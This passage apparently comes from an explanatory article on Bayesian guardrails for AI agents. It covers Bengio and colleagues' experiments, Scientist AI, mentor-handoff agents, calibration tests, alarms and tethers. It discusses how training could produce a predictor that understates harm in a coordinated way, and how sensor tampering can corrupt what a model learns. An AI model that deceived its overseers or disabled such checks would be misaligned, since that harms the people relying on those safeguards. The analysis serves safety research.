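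However, nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory. If that weight might be one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, so the planner must consider some very implausible theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. The prior gave equal probability to 1,024 possible reward rules, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Middle values of α performed much like the posterior average. With large values, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Across all actions, it still overestimated the risk more often than the theory required, because it was too cautious about the less dangerous ones.

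Even with the true rule, a guardrail that allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per step let many explosions happen. An agent that took that risk on each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. As with the exploration limit, the bound applies to each decision separately, so the risk builds up over many steps.

The method also depends on how the system records harm. If a broken sensor registers falls as safe steps, the data will favour the theory that predicts the sensor's readings over the theory that predicts actual falls. Until the sensor first misrecords a fall, the two theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the planner is likely to keep both, and if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the planner can avoid actions that would disable the sensor. After a misrecorded fall, the data may eliminate the true theory.

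### Later work on Bayesian guardrails

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. The paper's design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that has no goals of its own and approximates a posterior over statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

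Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the other is the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that the product should be small, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

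The theorem measures danger according to the posterior, so it does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. An honest program that calculated the robot's posterior perfectly, but from a model that omits weather, would still forecast a fall probability of 0.10 on a wet day.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also have to assume that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, because answers that are each acceptable might together create a large risk. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the probability of harm would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

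*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers a different guarantee, for an agent that has a very broad Bayesian prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation look risky. The paper proves that the agent's optimising policy will not trigger any given low-complexity event before a mentor has. The protection therefore depends on how the mentors behave. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

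### Practical checks

*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. A planner that relies on a posterior should therefore look for evidence that its model is wrong.

The planner can test its calibration on data it did not use for learning. If its forecasts are calibrated, 500 held-out steps with a forecast 4% chance of a fall should produce about 20 falls, and 35 or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 such tests. The planner should check the riskiest actions separately, because the guardrail experiment shows that caution about safe actions can hide errors about dangerous ones.

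Calibration tests are weak at detecting errors in forecasts of rare harm. If the forecast probability of a fall is 1 in 10,000 per step and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 steps will still contain no falls about 37% of the time. Held-out data from an old policy also can't be used to check forecasts for actions that only the new policy takes. The planner can test those actions in a simulator or with a tether before relying on the forecasts.

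Simulation can also measure the coverage of a bound. The planner fixes a fall probability, generates many datasets from it and counts how often the bound is at least as high as that probability. Repeating this for several fall probabilities would reveal the weakness of the Beta(1,99) prior before the robot takes a step.

Predictive tests compare patterns in the data with patterns that the model would produce. In the weather example, the total of 1,000 falls exactly matches a fall probability of 0.10, but the daily totals do not fit the model. Under the model, a day of 100 steps without a fall has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, yet half the days have no falls. A test reveals this mismatch only if someone groups the steps by day, so these tests work best when engineers can suggest what the model might have missed.

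If the system may change, the planner can set an alarm, such as one that stops the robot whenever a fall comes within 20 steps of the previous one. At a fall probability of 0.001, false alarms would occur about once in 50,000 steps. If worn motors raised the probability to 0.05, the alarm would take an average of 51 steps to go off, and the robot would fall two or three times in that period. Where a fall is unacceptable, the planner needs an earlier warning sign, such as small slips or an unusual motor current.

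Some errors will get past every test, so the system also needs safeguards that do not depend on the posterior, such as a tether for the robot. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI's predictor with independent verification and operational controls across the wider system.

The planner should not assume that the tether and the robot fail independently. Suppose that, averaged over all days, the tether fails 1% of the time and the robot's fall probability is 0.10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the robot on each step. But if the tether fails only on wet days, when its failure rate is 2% and the robot's fall probability is 0.2, the average chance of loss per step is 1 in 500. Engineers should therefore test the tether in the conditions where the robot is most likely to fall.
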